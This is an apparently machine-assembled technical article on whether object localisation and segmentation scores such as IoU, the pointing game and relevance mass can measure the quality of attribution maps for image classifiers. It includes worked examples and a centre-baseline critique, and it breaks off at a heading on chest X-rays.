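# Whether object localisation and segmentation scores can measure the quality of machine-learning explanations

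## Explanations, annotated objects and three kinds of quality

Image classifiers are programs, today nearly always neural networks, that take a photograph and return a label such as "bird". A network stores what it has learned as millions of numbers, which nobody can read as reasons for its labels. Explainable artificial intelligence is the research field that tries to present those reasons in a form people can follow. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how the field tests its methods, defines an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that people understand.

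For images, the usual explanation is an attribution map, a heatmap that gives each pixel or region a number for its importance to the model's output. Researchers often grade the map against an annotation, which is a box or pixel mask that people have drawn around an object, a body part or a medical finding. The grade is an overlap score, meaning any measure of agreement between map and annotation. How useful such a score is depends on which of three qualities one wants to measure: whether the explanation is right about the model, whether it covers everything the model relied on, or whether it helps the person who receives it.

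Suppose a classifier has learned only from photographs and their labels, with no boxes or outlines. It receives a photograph of a wading bird among reeds and returns "bird". A second program then produces a heatmap that highlights the bird's head and body, which is offered as the reason for the label. Most people would accept this explanation because the heatmap matches the bird, even though it is meant to describe the classifier.

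### How the maps come about

Sarpong and Commey (2026) express the shared idea mathematically in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. A model $f$ turns an input $x$ of $d$ numbers into a score $f(x)$, here the score for "bird". Each attribution method has its own way of dividing the credit for that score among the inputs, and returns the result as another $d$ numbers, $\phi(f,x)$.

Gradient methods compute the derivative $\partial y_c/\partial x_i$, which measures how sensitive the score $y_c$ for class $c$ is to a tiny change in one pixel $x_i$. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients for training, gives all these derivatives in one pass. Raw gradients make noisy pictures, so researchers have refined the method. Integrated Gradients, for instance, averages the gradient along a straight line from a blank baseline image to the photograph, then multiplies the average by the difference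 between the two images.

Class activation mapping (CAM) works from the network's last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. CAM multiplies each grid by the weight that the classifier's final layer gives it for "bird" and adds the results. This needs a network with a particular kind of final layer. Grad-CAM drops that requirement by taking the weights from gradients. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, give the steps: send the class score back to the feature maps $A^k$, average the gradient over all grid positions $(u,v)$ to get one weight per map, and form the weighted sum,

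$$M^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big),\qquad \alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}},$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The grid is much coarser than the photograph, so after enlargement the glow over the bird is a soft blob.

Perturbation methods change the photograph and record how the network's output changes, without using the network's internals. The simplest method slides a grey window across the image and records where the score for "bird" falls. RISE covers the image with many random masks, weights each mask by the model's score for the masked image, and adds up the weighted masks. Each map takes a lot of computation because the model must run many times.

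Relevance propagation starts from the class score and passes it back layer by layer. In the simplest version each unit $i$ shares its relevance $R_i$ among the units $j$ that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_j=\sum_i \frac{x_j^+w_{ji}^+}{\sum_{j'}x_{j'}^+w_{j'i}^+}\,R_i .$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight of its connection to $i$, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the amount that started at the top layer.

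Attention maps come from transformers, networks that cut the photograph into patches and compute, at each layer, how strongly every patch draws on every other. A map can show the attention weights from a single layer, or combine all layers by multiplying their weight matrices together, which is called attention rollout. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that rollout gives the same map of a photograph for every class, so in a picture of a bird and a dog, the maps for "bird" and "dog" are identical. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) repeats the more general warning that a patch can receive high attention without being important for the final class.

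These methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of importance. Choosing among the maps therefore requires a measure of their quality.

### Why annotated objects became the yardstick

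Nobody has a record of what the classifier relied on, so a map cannot be graded by comparing it with one. People cannot supply that record from their own judgement either. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observe that people who understood a model well enough to check an explanation of it would not need the explanation. Theirs is an opinion paper about language models, but the argument also applies to images. When a map looks wrong, for instance because it highlights the reeds, the map alone does not show whether the fault lies in the method that drew it or in the classifier, which may really have used the reeds.

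The correct explanation also depends on the question asked. AlRegib and Prabhushankar illustrate this with a toy example of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird. To explain why the label is "spoonbill", a method might highlight the head and body. Flamingos have the same colour and body shape, so explaining why the label is "spoonbill" rather than "flamingo" requires a map that highlights the neck, which lacks the flamingo's S-curve. Both maps could be correct for the same classifier and photograph, and the bird's outline is the same in both cases.

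Object outlines, however, are plentiful, because other branches of computer vision need them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes localisation as finding a single object in an image, and semantic segmentation as predicting a class label for every pixel. Datasets for these tasks include Pascal VOC, with 20 classes, and COCO, with 80 object categories. Researchers usually test attribution maps on an easier task, binary object localisation, which means separating the object from its background, or drawing a box around it, without naming parts or other classes. The data are free and already annotated, so a computer can score thousands of maps in an afternoon.

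The annotators who drew the mask around the bird never saw the classifier, so the mask would be the same for a good classifier, a bad one, or one with random weights. Using it to evaluate an explanation therefore requires an assumption about what the classifier relied on.

### Correctness, completeness, plausibility and usefulness

To see how much depends on the assumption, suppose somebody knew that the classifier relied only on the beak and the reeds behind it in the bird photograph.

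Correctness is how well the explanation matches what the model relied on. Many papers, including Jacovi and Goldberg's, call this faithfulness. Completeness is how much of what the model relied on the explanation covers. Nauta and colleagues list the two separately among twelve properties, describing correctness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". Extreme cases show why they are separate. A map that highlights a single pixel on the beak may be correct but leaves out nearly everything, while one that highlights the entire photograph evenly leaves nothing out but gives wrong importance values almost everywhere.

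Some of the mathematical literature uses "completeness" in a narrower sense. Sarpong and Commey use it for a summation rule, under which the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's scores for the input and the baseline. A map can satisfy this rule exactly while assigning the attributions to the wrong pixels, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the map covers the evidence.

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people expect or find convincing. The most plausible map would probably be a clean silhouette of the bird. For this classifier, that map would be incorrect, because it highlights wings the classifier did not use, and incomplete, because it misses the reeds. The correct and complete map, which shows a beak and a patch of vegetation, would look like a malfunction to most viewers. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with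 faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may then be worse than an odd one, which would put the judge on guard.

Usefulness is a measured improvement in what people can do when they have the explanation. It does not follow from the other qualities. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that explains its decisions about texts by highlighting random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking explanations and so make better decisions, although every highlight misrepresents how the model reached its decision. An explanation can also be useful without being plausible. A map that highlighted the top left corner of the photograph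 whenever the classifier was likely to be wrong would help anyone who knew what the signal meant, even though it would make no sense as a description of the evidence.

The opposite failure is more ordinary. If a different classifier relies only on the whole bird, and the map shows exactly that, the map is correct, complete and plausible. But it doesn't help a person decide whether "bird" is the right label, because they could already see the bird.

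*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on explanations in words, still takes this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg, along with their view that faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg also concluded from the distinction that tests of faithfulness should not use gold labels provided by people, because such labels reflect what people think the model should do and push the test towards plausibility. This rule bears directly on masks and boxes, though they argue for it and do not test it. Some classifiers may still rely, for some photographs, on just what people would expect. A mask would then be a fair guide to correctness, but only for someone who had established the match by other means.

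### Overlap scores as proxy tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, classify tests of explanations by how closely they resemble real use. In an application-grounded test, real users do the real task. For example, ornithologists count birds with the classifier's help, and the experimenter compares their errors with and without the maps. A human-grounded test still uses people but simplifies the task. Volunteers might choose the better of two maps, or predict from the photograph and the map which label the model will give. A functionally grounded test replaces human subjects with a proxy task, which has a known answer and stands in for a direct measurement of explanation quality.

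Overlap scores belong to the functionally grounded tests. People drew the masks, but nobody looks at the explanation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once somebody has validated the kind of model or constraint in question, for example in experiments with people. They also allow proxies for methods that are not yet mature, and where experiments on people would be unethical. They have in mind validation for people, which is evidence of usefulness but little evidence of correctness if Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful. Anyone who reads an overlap score as a sign of both therefore needs separate evidence that high-scoring maps help people and that they match what models relied on.

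The score needs checking even as a stand-in for human opinion. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, describe the standard practice as treating object masks as ground-truth explanations and using the resulting score as a proxy for human evaluation. They asked people whether Grad-CAM maps lined up with the objects in photographs. Participants accepted maps that extended beyond the object more readily than maps that covered too little of it. Their answers also depended on whether the map was drawn as a heatmap, contour lines or a plain mask, which an overlap score does not take into account.

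There is a serious case for evaluating explanations without user studies. Nauta and colleagues collect the arguments that such studies are slow, expensive and hard to replicate, and that they favour simple explanations close to what users already expect over methods that reflect the network more accurately. The objection about expectations is fair, but it also applies to overlap scores, because a mask of the bird records what people expect an explanation to highlight.

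The same survey found that, of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, 33% offered only hand-picked examples, 58% measured something, and 22% ran a study with users. Of those that measured something, 73 measured exactly one of the twelve properties, often coherence, which is the survey's name for plausibility. The survey also classes comparison with an expected explanation from domain knowledge as a test of coherence, and lists about sixty papers that make this comparison on images, text and other data. Its table of which test can measure which property does not mark the comparison as measuring correctness or completeness.

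### From an ability of classifiers to evidence for explanations

The early papers made a different claim. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, who introduced gradient saliency maps for image classifiers in 2013, used them to find objects with a network trained only on image labels. Zhou and colleagues did the same with CAM in 2016. AlRegib and Prabhushankar trace the definition of a visual explanation as a localisation map to the CAM paper. That definition rests on the argument that networks localise the objects they recognise without being trained to do so. The finding that classifiers could localise objects was interesting and also practical, since boxes and masks are expensive and labels are cheap. Annotations are the right standard for judging object localisation because they mark where the object is.

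Researchers soon combined explanation with localisation. The 2017 Grad-CAM paper by Selvaraju and colleagues has both in its title, which describes visual explanations "via gradient-based localization". Earlier work had treated a map that found the object as evidence about the classifier, but later papers treated it as evidence in favour of the method that produced the map.

Chefer and colleagues, for example, propose a method for transformers that combines relevance propagation with gradients. They test it in part on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs from 445 categories with object masks. They treat each explanation map as a soft segmentation of the photograph and compare it with the mask. Their method scored 61.95% on mean intersection over union, a standard measure of overlap, against 57.94% for the best earlier method in the comparison and 40.82% for Grad-CAM. They also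 report perturbation tests, which hide parts of the input and record how the model's output changes, and they present both sets of results as evidence of a better explanation.

They also write that it is not clear whether one should expect a map to contain all the pixels of the object or only the sparse locations that cause the label to win. They add that maps of the whole object serve later applications better, which is a gain in a downstream task, and make a favourable impression on people, which is a gain in plausibility. They decline to settle the question and aim to do well on the field's accepted benchmarks. That is reasonable for one paper, but what the segmentation figures show depends on the answer.

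Newer work still judges explanations by how well they fit the object, sometimes without computing a score. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a second network to map a classifier's evidence in a single pass. They train it on two perturbation tests, deletion and insertion, which remove or restore pixels in the map's order of importance and track the class score. Neither test uses the object's outline, yet they count "sharper" and "boundary-aligned" maps as an improvement and show examples in which the highlighted area follows the object's edge. For the bird in the reeds, a crisp edge would be a merit only if the classifier had relied on the bird right up to its outline and on nothing beyond it.

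## How localisation and segmentation scores are computed

A heatmap has a number at every pixel, whereas the outline of an object, such as a bird, only divides the pixels into inside and outside. To compare them, one can turn the heatmap into an area by keeping only the pixels above some value, or keep all the numbers and check whether the large ones fall inside the outline. This choice can change which of two heatmaps of the same photograph scores higher.

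In the formulas below, $s_p$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, $O$ is the set of pixels inside the annotation, and $N$ is the number of pixels in the photograph. Some attribution methods produce negative values, which must be handled before scoring, for example by setting them to zero.

### From a heatmap to a box

Many datasets have only boxes, so researchers often turn the map into a box as well. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, the paper that introduced CAM, used a procedure that many later papers follow. For the wading bird it runs like this:

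1. Enlarge the map from its coarse grid to the size of the photograph.
2. Normalise it, for instance by dividing every value by the largest, so that the hottest pixel has the value 1.
3. Keep only the pixels above a threshold, which in the CAM paper is 20% of the maximum. This may leave several islands, say one on the bird and a smaller one in the reeds.
4. Keep the largest connected region and discard the rest.
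5. Draw the tightest upright rectangle around that region.
6. Compare the rectangle with the box that an annotator drew.

The comparison in the last step uses intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that two regions share by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(P,G)=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|P\cup G|}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that do not overlap. Zhou and colleagues used the error measures of ILSVRC, the ImageNet recognition contest, under which a guess is correct if the class is right and the IoU with the annotated box is at least 0.5. Two boxes of equal size reach 0.5 only if the overlap covers at least two thirds of each box.

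The contest allowed five guesses per image, so they ran the procedure for each of the network's five most likely classes. Their best network, a version of GoogLeNet with a 14 by 14 grid, failed on 43.0% of the validation images. The ordinary GoogLeNet classified better but failed on 49.3%, and they attributed this higher error to its coarser 7 by 7 grid. For the contest's test images, they also tried another rule, which drew a tight and a loose box for each of the top two classes and a loose box for the third. This rule cut the same network's error from 42.9% to 37.1%, so the score depends partly on how the boxes are drawn.

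An earlier procedure relied more on the photograph itself. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman worried that thresholding the saliency map would keep only the most distinctive part of an object. So they used the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object's colours and the lowest 30% as samples of the background's. GraphCut, a segmentation algorithm, then divided the image by colour, and they drew the box around the largest connected region. This may well recover more whole objects, but when a white bird stands against dark reeds, much of the outline comes from the colour contrast, so a good box is weaker evidence about the saliency map.

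### Scores for boxes and masks

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), a paper on testing object-finders that learned only from image labels, defines box accuracy as the share of $M$ test images in which the predicted box passes:

$$\mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{IoU}\big(\mathrm{box}(s^{(n)},\tau),\,B^{(n)}\big)\ge\delta\Big].$$

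Here $\tau$ is the threshold on the map, $\delta$ is the minimum IoU for a box to count as correct, $B^{(n)}$ is the annotated box for image $n$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Box accuracy takes the true class as given, so classification errors do not lower the score as they do in the contest's measure.

The paper's main score, MaxBoxAcc, fixes $\delta$ at 0.5 and reports the accuracy at whichever $\tau$ gives the best result. *MinMaxCAM* (2021) explains that this replaced the preset threshold of 0.2 used in earlier work because the best value differs between datasets, networks and methods. In *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), for example, a threshold of 45% of the maximum gave good boxes on a radar image, while 30% included too much background. Choosing the best threshold is fairer to the methods, but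 finding it requires annotations, so the same annotations are used both to set the boxes and to score them.

MaxBoxAcc still counts each predicted box as either a pass or a fail. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) notes that boxes with an IoU of 49.9% and 1% both score zero. On CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs, it contrasts a MaxBoxAcc of 98.45%, which makes the task look solved, with an IoU of 73.12%. It recommends reporting both.

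A revised score in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) softens the criterion by averaging over $\delta$ values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It also uses the boxes around all connected regions, because keeping only the largest region relies on the assumption that the object is usually large.

When a dataset has pixel masks, the box becomes unnecessary. Let $P$ be the pixels that survive the threshold. The IoU of $P$ and $O$ then measures overlap directly. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the two agree, whether both count the pixel as object or both count it as background:

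$$\mathrm{PixAcc}=\frac{|P\cap O|+|\bar P\cap\bar O|}{N},$$

where the bar means "all other pixels". If the bird fills a quarter of the photograph, a map that highlights nothing has a pixel accuracy of 0.75. Mean IoU corrects for some of this by computing an IoU for each class and averaging. With only an object and a background, it is

$$\mathrm{mIoU}=\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{IoU}(P,O)+\mathrm{IoU}(\bar P,\bar O)\big],$$

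so the blank map would get 0 for the object, 0.75 for the background and 0.375 overall. Other papers average the object's IoU alone over many images, which gives the blank map 0.

Sarpong and Commey describe a version of IoU that takes the $k$ highest-ranked pixels as the predicted mask, instead of setting the threshold at a fraction of the maximum. This fixes the mask's area in advance, so the attribution values determine only where the mask lies.

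### Scores that work on the map's own numbers

The pointing game uses a single pixel. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced it to test how well a map separates one class from another. Their concern was with photographs that contain several objects. In one of their examples, a map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra in the same picture, until they subtracted a second map for "not an elephant". In the game, each map points at its highest value, which is a hit if it lies on an object of the right class. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, give the score as

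$$\mathrm{PG}=\frac{\#\text{hits}}{\#\text{hits}+\#\text{misses}}.$$

Some papers count a hit anywhere in the object's box, and others only inside its mask. The box is easier to hit because its corners usually contain background.

Because the rest of the map has no effect on the result, Li and colleagues added a score that keeps all pixels above half the maximum and computes the share of them that lie on the object, $|P\cap O|/|P|$. They compared seven attribution methods on photographs from Pascal VOC and COCO. RISE, the method that averages random masks, did fairly well in the pointing game but scored lowest on the new measure. Its maps tended to peak on the object but had noise scattered over the background.

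A threshold of half the maximum is still a choice, and one can avoid it by adding up the values. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total that falls on the object:

$$\mathrm{Mass}=\frac{\sum_{p\in O}s_p}{\sum_{p}s_p}.$$

The measure has several names. Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, calls it "attribution localization" and credits it to Kohlbrenner and colleagues. The name "relevance mass" comes from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), which applied the measure to computer-generated scenes. Other papers call it the "energy pointing game".

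*The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) uses nearly the same formula, but first widens the mask with a 9 by 9 window because the area just outside an object's edge may matter for its classification. This adds a margin of four pixels on each side, which barely changes the area of a large object but nearly doubles that of an object 20 pixels square.

Their examples show that the pointing game ignores how much of a map's mass falls on the right object. Maps for "zebra" and "person" both scored a hit, although the first had 61.6% of its mass on the right object and the second only 14.7%. In maps for "horse" and "boat", the highest pixel narrowly missed the object, yet 64.6% and 52.6% of the mass was in the right place. The two measures also rank methods differently. On ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, guided backpropagation came third of six methods by mass and last in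 the pointing game.

Relevance rank accuracy, also from the CLEVR-XAI work, uses the order of the values instead of their size. If the object has $K=|O|$ pixels, the score takes the $K$ highest pixels of the map and counts how many lie on the object:

$$\mathrm{Rank}=\frac{|\mathrm{Top}_K(s)\cap O|}{K}.$$

The annotation sets the cut-off, so nobody has to choose one. A perfect score means every object pixel ranks above every background pixel, however small the difference between them.

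Pixel average precision goes through all thresholds. At each threshold $\tau$, precision is the share of the highlighted pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the map highlights:

$$\mathrm{Prec}(\tau)=\frac{|P_\tau\cap O|}{|P_\tau|},\qquad \mathrm{Rec}(\tau)=\frac{|P_\tau\cap O|}{|O|},$$

$$\mathrm{PxAP}=\sum_{l}\mathrm{Prec}(\tau_l)\big(\mathrm{Rec}(\tau_l)-\mathrm{Rec}(\tau_{l-1})\big).$$

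The thresholds run from high to low, and each term weights the precision by the part of the object newly covered at that threshold. For a single photograph, the score depends only on how the map's values rank the pixels. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* pools the pixels of all test images before counting, so its score also depends on whether each map was normalised separately. The longer paper on the same protocol also averages over classes, so that each class contributes equally.

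### One object, two maps

A small example shows the differences. A photograph is divided into a 4-by-4 grid of cells, and the object fills a 2-by-2 block. Map A has 0.40 on one object cell, 0 on the other three, and 0.05 on each of the 12 cells outside the object. Map B has 0.15 on each object cell, 0.18 on one cell outside, and 0.02 on each of the other 11. The values in each map add up to 1.

| Score | Threshold | What matters about the values | Map A | Map B |
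|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | none | place of the largest | hit | miss |
| Relevance mass accuracy | none | size | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | set by object size | order | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Pixel average precision | all in turn | order | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| IoU | 50% of maximum | size relative to maximum | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Pixel accuracy | 50% of maximum | size relative to maximum | 0.81 | 0.94 |
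| Mean IoU | 50% of maximum | size relative to maximum | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| IoU | 90% of maximum | size relative to maximum | 0.25 | 0 |

Map A scores a hit in the pointing game because its peak is on the object, while map B misses because one stray cell has a slightly higher value than the object's cells. At a threshold of half the maximum, A keeps one of the object's four cells, for an IoU of 1/4, and B keeps all four plus the stray cell, for an IoU of 4/5. At 90% of the maximum, A still keeps its one correct cell, but B keeps only the stray cell because its cut-off is now 0.162 and the object's cells have a value of 0.15.

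Scores based on the size of the values can also change when the order of the cells stays the same. For example, squaring all the values to give the heatmaps more contrast raises map A's mass on the object from 0.40 to 0.84 and B's from 0.60 to 0.71, so A now leads. The pointing game, rank accuracy and average precision do not change. Ordinary normalisation can also affect mass. Dividing by the maximum does not, but subtracting the smallest value first, as many programs do, raises B's mass to 0.76 and leaves A's unchanged.

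Box accuracy also depends on whether diagonal neighbours count as connected. With the CAM threshold of 20%, A's box is a single cell and fails. B again keeps five cells. If the stray cell touches the object only at a corner, some programs treat it as separate, and the box fits the object perfectly. Others treat it as connected, so the box is 3 by 3 cells with an IoU of 4/9, and B fails too.

Map B is the better silhouette of the object, apart from one cell, but A could be right and B wrong about where the strongest evidence is. Chefer and colleagues left open whether a map should cover the whole object, while Li and colleagues say that it need not. Highlighting only a few parts of the object lowers a map's IoU and rank accuracy, but not its pointing game score.

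### The same disagreement in explanations of CLIP

A 2025 comparison shows the same pattern at full scale. CLIP rates how well a photograph matches a piece of text, and an attribution map highlights the areas behind the rating. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed *Grad-ECLIP*, a gradient-based method for drawing such maps, and compared it with earlier methods on 12,419 photographs from 919 ImageNet categories, all with object masks. Its closest rival was CLIPSurgery, which compares the features of each image patch with those of the text. The comparison also includes a version of Grad-ECLIP without its spatial weights, which scale each patch by how closely it matches the model's summary of the whole image.

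| Method | Pointing game | Energy pointing game | Average precision | Pixel accuracy | Mask IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPSurgery | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Grad-ECLIP without spatial weights | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.33 |

Grad-ECLIP clearly leads on the first three scores, and CLIPSurgery leads on the last two. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the maps. CLIPSurgery tends to give high values to all of the object's pixels, so a threshold recovers most of the object. But it also gives high values to pixels outside the object, so the map's peak and much of its mass may fall there. Grad-ECLIP's maps are more concentrated and cover less of the object.

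In the 4 by 4 example, B had a higher average precision than A, whereas CLIPSurgery, which resembles B, has a lower average precision than Grad-ECLIP. The number of stray cells explains the difference. If B has six cells at 0.18 outside the object instead of one, its average precision falls to 0.40, below A's 0.44, and its share of mass falls to 0.33, below A's 0.40. Its IoU at half the maximum also falls to 0.40, but remains well above A's 0.25. With this change, B and A rank in the same order as CLIPSurgery and Grad-ECLIP on four of the five scores.

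Pixel accuracy is the exception. In the altered example it favours A by 0.81 to 0.63, because each of the six wrongly highlighted cells counts as an error. The paper may have calculated it differently, since it reports a pixel accuracy of 0.03 for CLIP's raw attention maps, which are extremely sparse. A nearly blank prediction gets most of the background right, so it could hardly score that low under the usual definition. A version that gives credit only for pixels on the object would fit the result better. It would also fit the paper's remark that high values inside the mask are an advantage on this score.

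The version without spatial weights is the best evidence for Zhao and colleagues' explanation, because it changes one part of the method and uses the same model and photographs. They say the weights remove noise around the object but also lower the values on it. Adding the weights improved the pointing game, the energy pointing game and average precision, but worsened pixel accuracy and mask IoU. If the table had included only the last two scores, the weights would have seemed to make the method worse.

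## How much of a score comes from position, size and threshold

A map can do fairly well on all of these scores without any connection to the photograph it is supposed to describe. People who photograph a bird usually make it large and put it near the middle, and collectors of image datasets like pictures with an obvious subject. A fixed point at the centre of the frame therefore often lands on the object, which is all the pointing game requires. Similarly, if the annotated box fills at least half of a photograph, a predicted box covering the whole photograph has an IoU of at least 0.5 and counts as correct.

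Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) point out in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* that most attribution methods do not start from a definition of what makes a region important to the network. Researchers justify the maps afterwards, by showing that they highlight the relevant objects or that changing the highlighted regions has a large effect on the output. Highlighting the relevant objects supports a method only to the extent that its maps score higher than a map that ignores the image.

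### A blob in the middle of the picture

Choe, Oh and colleagues measured that margin in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. Their centre baseline is the same round blob for every photograph, hottest in the middle and fading towards the edges. They compared it with CAM, several methods designed to improve on CAM, and a small segmentation network trained on 5 to 25 annotated photographs per class. The table gives percentages averaged over three network architectures. The ImageNet column shows box accuracy at the best threshold, averaged over three IoU requirements, and the other two columns show pixel average precision.

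| Map | ImageNet | CUB birds | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre baseline | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 |
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 |
| Best later method | 62.6 | 69.8 | 60.1 |
| Network trained on a few annotated images | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 |

CAM beats the blob by 13 to 15 points, so it does find objects. But someone who saw only CAM's 62.4 would probably assume the scale starts at zero, when the blob, which is drawn without using the photograph, already scores 48.9. The network that scored best learned only to mark objects and doesn't explain any classifier.

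Choe and colleagues also scored gradient-based attribution maps on OpenImages. Integrated Gradients scored about 57, below CAM. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, scored about 44 when they averaged its maps over noisy copies of the photograph, below the blob's score. They had blurred all these maps heavily because a wide blur raised the scores. Blurring adds no information about the classifier, so some of the gain must come from making the maps more like the blob.

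The baseline's score depends on the width of its centred blob. Programs try only a fixed list of thresholds, and *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) notes that blobs of different widths then yield different boxes and scores. If programs tried every threshold, the width would make no difference, because lowering the threshold on any centred blob produces centred boxes of every size.

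Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) used a similar control when they tested *READ*, their attribution method for video classifiers, on 300 clips with boxes around hands and objects. A point at the centre of the frame fell inside a box 70% of the time. Integrated Gradients also scored 70%, and Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, scored 66%, so neither did better than the fixed point. READ scored 81%, and MambaLRP, a relevance propagation method, scored 90%.

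A second measure was the IoU between the hottest quarter of the map and the boxes over the whole clip. The control scored 0.32, READ 0.33 and MambaLRP 0.35. The pointing game separates READ and MambaLRP from the control, but the IoU hardly does. Trędowicz and colleagues say the control scores highly because annotated objects tend to appear near the centre, and they recommend testing localisation alongside faithfulness.

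The same control does badly at locating events in time. COIN, a collection of instructional videos, marks when each step of a task begins and ends. The control's hottest frame fell within the marked step in only 7% of clips, against 44% to 52% for random maps. This is probably because the control repeats one blob in every frame, so all frames tie for hottest, and a program that breaks the tie by choosing the first frame will often pick one from before the step begins. Layer-CAM's results fit this explanation, since with the two larger networks its peak fell on the first frame in about 70% of COIN clips and it also scored well below random maps. The hardest control to beat therefore depends on the data, and a centre baseline alone may be too easy to beat.

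### Progress that came from the evaluation

The centre baseline was part of a broader criticism that Choe, Oh and colleagues first published in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020). CAM tends to highlight an object's most distinctive part, such as a bird's head, so later methods tried to spread the heatmap over the whole object, often by hiding that part during training. Papers on these methods reported large gains. The share of images with both the right class and a good box rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on the CUB bird photographs, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

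Choe and colleagues retrained CAM and five of these methods using the same networks, the same number of annotated images for tuning and each method's own best threshold. Averaged over the three datasets, all five scored 0.5 to 3.7 points below CAM. Normalising the maps differently changed little. CutMix then led CAM by 0.2 points, and the other four still trailed.

Part of the earlier gains came from the threshold. Spreading the heat in a heatmap changes the box that a fixed 20% threshold produces, which can look like an improvement in the map. When each method used its best threshold, the boxes were of similar quality. Another part of the gains came from classification, which the older score also counted. Two of the methods raised average classification accuracy by 2.8 and 2.3 points without improving localisation.

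The methods were supposed to learn object positions from image labels alone, but their developers also used other information to tune them. They chose thresholds and other settings by inspecting a few example images, searching a grid of values or checking results on the test set. Choe and colleagues argue that some help of this kind is unavoidable, because labels alone do not determine where the object ends.

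Their argument grants the method an ideal classifier. Cut all the photographs into patches, and suppose a program knows exactly how probable the label "duck" is, given each kind of patch. Thresholding these probabilities recovers the duck's outline only if every kind of patch on the duck is at least as strong a sign of the label as every kind in the background. For the duck's feet and the water around it, the condition is

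$$\alpha=\frac{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet})}{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})}\ge 1 .$$

An invented example shows how the condition can fail. Half of all patches come from photographs of ducks and half from photographs of other birds. Feet make up 1% of the patches in the duck photographs and 0.5% in the others, while water makes up 40% and 5% respectively. A patch of feet then comes from a duck photograph with probability 1/1.5, or 0.67, and a patch of water with probability 40/45, or 0.89. That gives $\alpha=0.75$, and any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water. With the same amount of water, the condition would hold if only the duck photographs contained feet, because $p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet})$ would then be 1.

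As one remedy, Choe and colleagues suggest adding pictures of lakes without ducks. If water made up 40% of the patches in the other photographs too, its probability would fall to 0.5 and $\alpha$ would rise to 1.33. Until then, the ideal program loses points for highlighting water, although water is the stronger evidence for the label.

Their alternative allows tuning on a fixed number of annotated images, kept separate from the test images. Later work adopted this only in part. *MinMaxCAM* used the best-threshold score, but *Background Activation Suppression for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) still reports scores that mix classification with localisation, alongside one computed with the class given.

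### Position controls on chest X-rays

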